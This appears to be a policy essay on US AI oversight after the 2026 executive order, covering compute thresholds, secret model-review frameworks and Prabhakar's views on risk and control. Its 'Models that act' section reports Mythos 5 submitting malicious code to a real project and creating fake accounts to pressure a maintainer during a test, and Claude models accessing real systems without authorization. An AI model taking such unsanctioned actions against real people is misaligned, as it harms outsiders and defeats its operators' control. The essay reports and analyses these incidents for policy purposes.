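| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models), or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Result on a test of cyber capability |
| Duty | Mandatory reports on training, weights and red-team results | Voluntary access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Agency | Commerce Department | The NSA's director designates models; the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead on the framework |
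| Publicity | Thresholds and duties public; no requirement to publish companies' reports | Test classified; no requirement to publish the framework |

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the new test is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order because it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is partly right, since a capability test measures the danger more directly than compute does. But under the 2023 order, developers could calculate, as above, whether they had to report, and outsiders could make a decent guess, whereas under the 2026 order developers have to ask the government. The new test also covers only cyber capability, leaving out the biological weapons and self-replication that Biden's order included. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary system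 will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

### How voluntary it has been

The 2026 order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, so the company shut off the models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce lifted the controls about three weeks later, DW reported.

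In the meantime, OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The administration approved a broad release in early July. Two years earlier, while she was at OSTP, Prabhakar had told Patel that the office does not tell people to stop things, but this request came close to doing so.

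Critics on the right and left concluded that the program was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, made the same case at greater length, arguing that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It also noted that Biden's order, which Trump had campaigned against as a burden on innovation, asked much less of companies.

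A source told Axios that the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos, not because it was becoming stricter in general. That may be true, but it doesn't make the request much easier to refuse. Just Security published an argument that courts would quickly block any attempt to turn the 2026 order into a permit system, since the order invokes no statute that could support one. But the government used a separate power, export controls, to achieve for three weeks what the order says it does not authorize.

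### The framework since August

Officials finished the framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They did not publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework:

- covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either;
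- excludes open models;
- requires the government to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and log who does;
- involves officials from several agencies in each review.

The administration encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a test of an early version may miss what later training adds. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry did not know the terms. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models. He did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

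The best evidence that the system is in use comes from a lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It also requested records of the legal authority behind the framework, much as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had done with Biden's rule. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds. But it had to list the withheld records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming trusted partners cleared for early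 access to a covered model.

Those messages run from 25 June, the day Axios reported the request to OpenAI, to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners before the framework existed and was still doing so at least six weeks after finishing it. The list does not identify the companies or models, or show whether any review led a developer to change or delay a release. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so he is not a neutral observer, but the government's reply two weeks later did not answer the question.

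## Her view of AI capability, catastrophic risk and control of the technology

The 2023 order picked out potentially dangerous models by their training compute. But Prabhakar told Patel that compute is only part of what makes AI capable, and that capability "always comes hand in hand with risks". She named three sources of both:

- more data and computing power, which had dominated the conversation because of large language models;
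- different kinds of data, such as biological, scientific and sensor data or administrative records about people;
- models placed in systems, especially systems that act online or in the physical world, "like a self-driving car or a missile".

A rule based on compute works well for tracking growth in scale, because it measures most of that growth directly, but it can miss a small model trained on unusual data. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological data, but made no similar allowance for other kinds of data. A model that uses administrative records to decide who gets a benefit may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch it.

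The amount of compute used to train a model also doesn't depend on how people later use it. Prabhakar had told Hendrix earlier that June that giving medical advice and thinking up new forms of poetry are completely different applications of a language model. She compared the problem to clinical trials, which establish that a drug is safe and effective enough for people with a particular disease. By that standard, people need to know a model's intended use before they can call it safe.

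### Compute as a measure of risk

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. Compute also tracks capability to some extent. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. The argument is strongest for rules like the 2023 order's, which only require developers to report, because a developer whose model is wrongly included just has some paperwork to do.

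One objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than seven months at the fastest.

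Developers can also spend compute after training. Inference is the running of a finished model, and a model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

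Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the order's threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and that extra inference helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. He also considers counting inference towards the threshold, but the regulation would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. That would bring it much closer to the regulation of uses that Prabhakar preferred.

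OpenAI soon provided an example with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the model probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still beat it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later stage that includes teaching a model to reason. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance.

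The compute threshold is too high to cover many present harms. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on real cases, and found that consumer-grade hardware could run nearly all of them. This finding assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, which Puri admits is not fully proven. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the ordinary work Puri tested, such as transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, took more compute than the harmful campaigns.

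The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator would have to keep raising the threshold to follow only the leading developers, but keep lowering it to catch a particular dangerous capability.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers to look at first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Ansari (2026) reaches much the same view in *Beyond Training* and rates twenty ways of governing models when people run them. The technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state that runs its own models.

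### Biological data and general-purpose models

Prabhakar expected the large advances in biology to come from models trained on biological data. Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024) records her saying, a month after the interview, that it had become conceivable to design and approve drugs in months, but "not because of large language models". Her example was AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold.

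General-purpose models have since moved into this field. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports lab evidence of binding across five targets. According to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026), about 11% of the designs bound, and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could already run protein-design workflows and reproduce published biological AI tools.

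Prabhakar overstated the difference between language models and biological models. A general-purpose model can now do some of the specialized work and can operate or rebuild specialized tools for the rest. But her point about data still holds for medicine. A protein that binds to its target in a laboratory may fail in a patient, and drug companies don't share most of the clinical records that would help predict this.

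One safeguard against the risks of unusual training data is to leave out the dangerous parts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends this for material such as restricted pathogen sequences, but also shows that it can fail. The developer of the protein model ESM3 had removed sensitive sequences from its training data, and testers could still often get the model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins. The review adds that biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls around them.

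### Models that act

In June 2024, the risk from AI systems that take actions was largely a forecast. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported in October that no real-world harm resulted (AISI 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the 43 test runs.

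The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Both were choices about the system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a testing partner mistakenly left them connected to the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. These cases support Prabhakar's claim that the same model carries different risks in different surroundings.

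The surroundings were only part of the cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

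This case does not fit Prabhakar's policy well. She wanted to regulate "the use by people who are doing things that create harm", but the testers had set a legitimate task and nobody had asked for an attack on outsiders. A law could still hold the people who run an agent responsible for what it does. Lawmakers would then need to specify what precautions these operators must take, and the operators could judge that only if they knew how the model tends to behave.

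### "It's the end of the world, and therefore we have to drive"

When Patel asked about the companies' warning that unregulated AI might kill everyone, he added that a policymaker needed a position on it.

Prabhakar found it ironic to argue that "it's the end of the world, and therefore we have to drive", and thought the whole conversation about AI's implications was "very garbled". "We're not philosophers," she said. She thought the government should act on present harms, such as deepfakes, and prepare to avoid later ones. She did not say whether she thought extinction was likely, or even possible.

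It is ironic that companies building AI warn of its dangers, but this counts against the companies more than against the warning. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still build it because it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. That reasoning is convenient for the company, but it also supports rules that bind all the rivals. Not everyone who gave the warning was selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, was a professor in Montreal.

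Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had argued for preparing early in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published a month before the interview. They warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. With most harms, a government can see the damage, pass a law and improve it later, but it has to prepare for an irreversible harm before there is clear evidence. They wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable models, restrict their autonomy and halt their development if they showed worrying abilities. Such powers take years to set up. *The Closing Window* gives another reason to hurry, which is that controls based on compute may become impossible as training gets cheaper.

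Prabhakar's order of priorities also had serious defenders. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing. Starting with present harms also lets a government learn by checking whether a measure worked. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take rapid progress more seriously than many earlier skeptics did, but still centre their response on institutional reform and society's resilience. Better defences against cyberattacks or epidemics help whether the threat comes from a criminal, a state or an AI agent.

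The argument for starting with present harms has merit, but a government does not learn how to stop an agent that ignores its limits by removing fake nudes. Prabhakar's position therefore depended on the second half of her sentence, about laying the groundwork. The 2023 order did some of that by including the evasion of human control among the dangers it covered. But it only required developers to report, which fell far short of what Bengio and Hinton wanted. Two years later, testers were watching models attack strangers in ways nobody had asked for, so there was less time to lay the groundwork than her answer suggested.

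### Why she thought the technology was hard to control

Patel thought AI might be heading for a "more controlled era of computing", in which only some people get powerful tools such as those for biological design. Prabhakar wasn't sure. She questioned whether control could work or the government would be trying to "hold water in your hand", and what control would cost.

She doubted whether controlling the technology could work because a model's weights are software, and "it's not like controlling nuclear materials", she said. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, and inspectors can account for the enriched material, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.

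The comparison is less one-sided for hardware. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which are scarce physical objects. Ord argues that heavy use of inference would also make stolen or published weights less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay to run them. Cheaper training and smaller models make the technology harder to control, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can spread advanced abilities even from models whose weights are secret, and some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

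Prabhakar's examples from biology and cybersecurity show how a ban on dangerous AI tools would also block their benefits. A tool for designing biological molecules could help to cure cancer or to make a weapon, and she thought making the weapon would get easier "unless we do the work to lock that down". A program that finds software vulnerabilities helps whoever uses it first, whether to patch them or to exploit them. That doesn't mean everyone should get these tools at the same time, and most later attempts at control have tried to give defenders a head start.

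Even after the broad release of GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities for trusted defenders. Its later model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. Like Prabhakar, OpenAI described both a benefit and a risk, saying that the model's skill at finding unknown flaws helps defenders fix them but also calls for stronger safeguards. Such limits can work because the company keeps the weights on its own servers and decides who can use which capabilities. They don't restrict open models, which trail the best closed ones by some months, so defenders get only a short head start.

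On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The Chinese drafters seem to have accepted Prabhakar's point about water, since they didn't try to recover technology that had already been released.

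A third attempt concerns knowledge that AI has produced, which may be harder to contain than model weights. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says the two companies have restricted access to weaknesses they found and are adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause this research, but the statement announces no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and opposes slowing the work. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Another team with a similar model could find the same weakness without stealing anything. Secrecy may still allow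 time to replace vulnerable systems.

Patel's guess about a more controlled era has been right for the strongest closed models, but Prabhakar's doubts have held up for everything people can copy or rediscover.

### Had AI levelled off?

Patel suggested that Prabhakar's job had calmed down since 2023 partly because "the capabilities of the AI systems have leveled off", and asked whether people were overestimating the rate of progress. Prabhakar agreed that there was hype, as with every exciting technology, but was "quite confident" that machine learning would bring really big shifts. When he pressed her on language models, she said she didn't know whether they would live up to expectations. That depended partly on the technology and partly on whether businesses could find applications where the answers were "robust and accurate enough".

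Patel's suggestion was reasonable in June 2024. Ord recounts that later that year, unnamed employees of leading companies told reporters that attempts to scale pre-training well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. But in September OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies then switched to using large amounts of compute to teach existing models to reason, which for a time brought comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

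AI did not level off. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder on LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

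Prabhakar was right to expect large shifts but too cautious about where they would come from. Much of the progress came from successors to the chatbots Patel was asking about, once developers trained them to reason and use tools.

Her question about robustness is still a good one. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.
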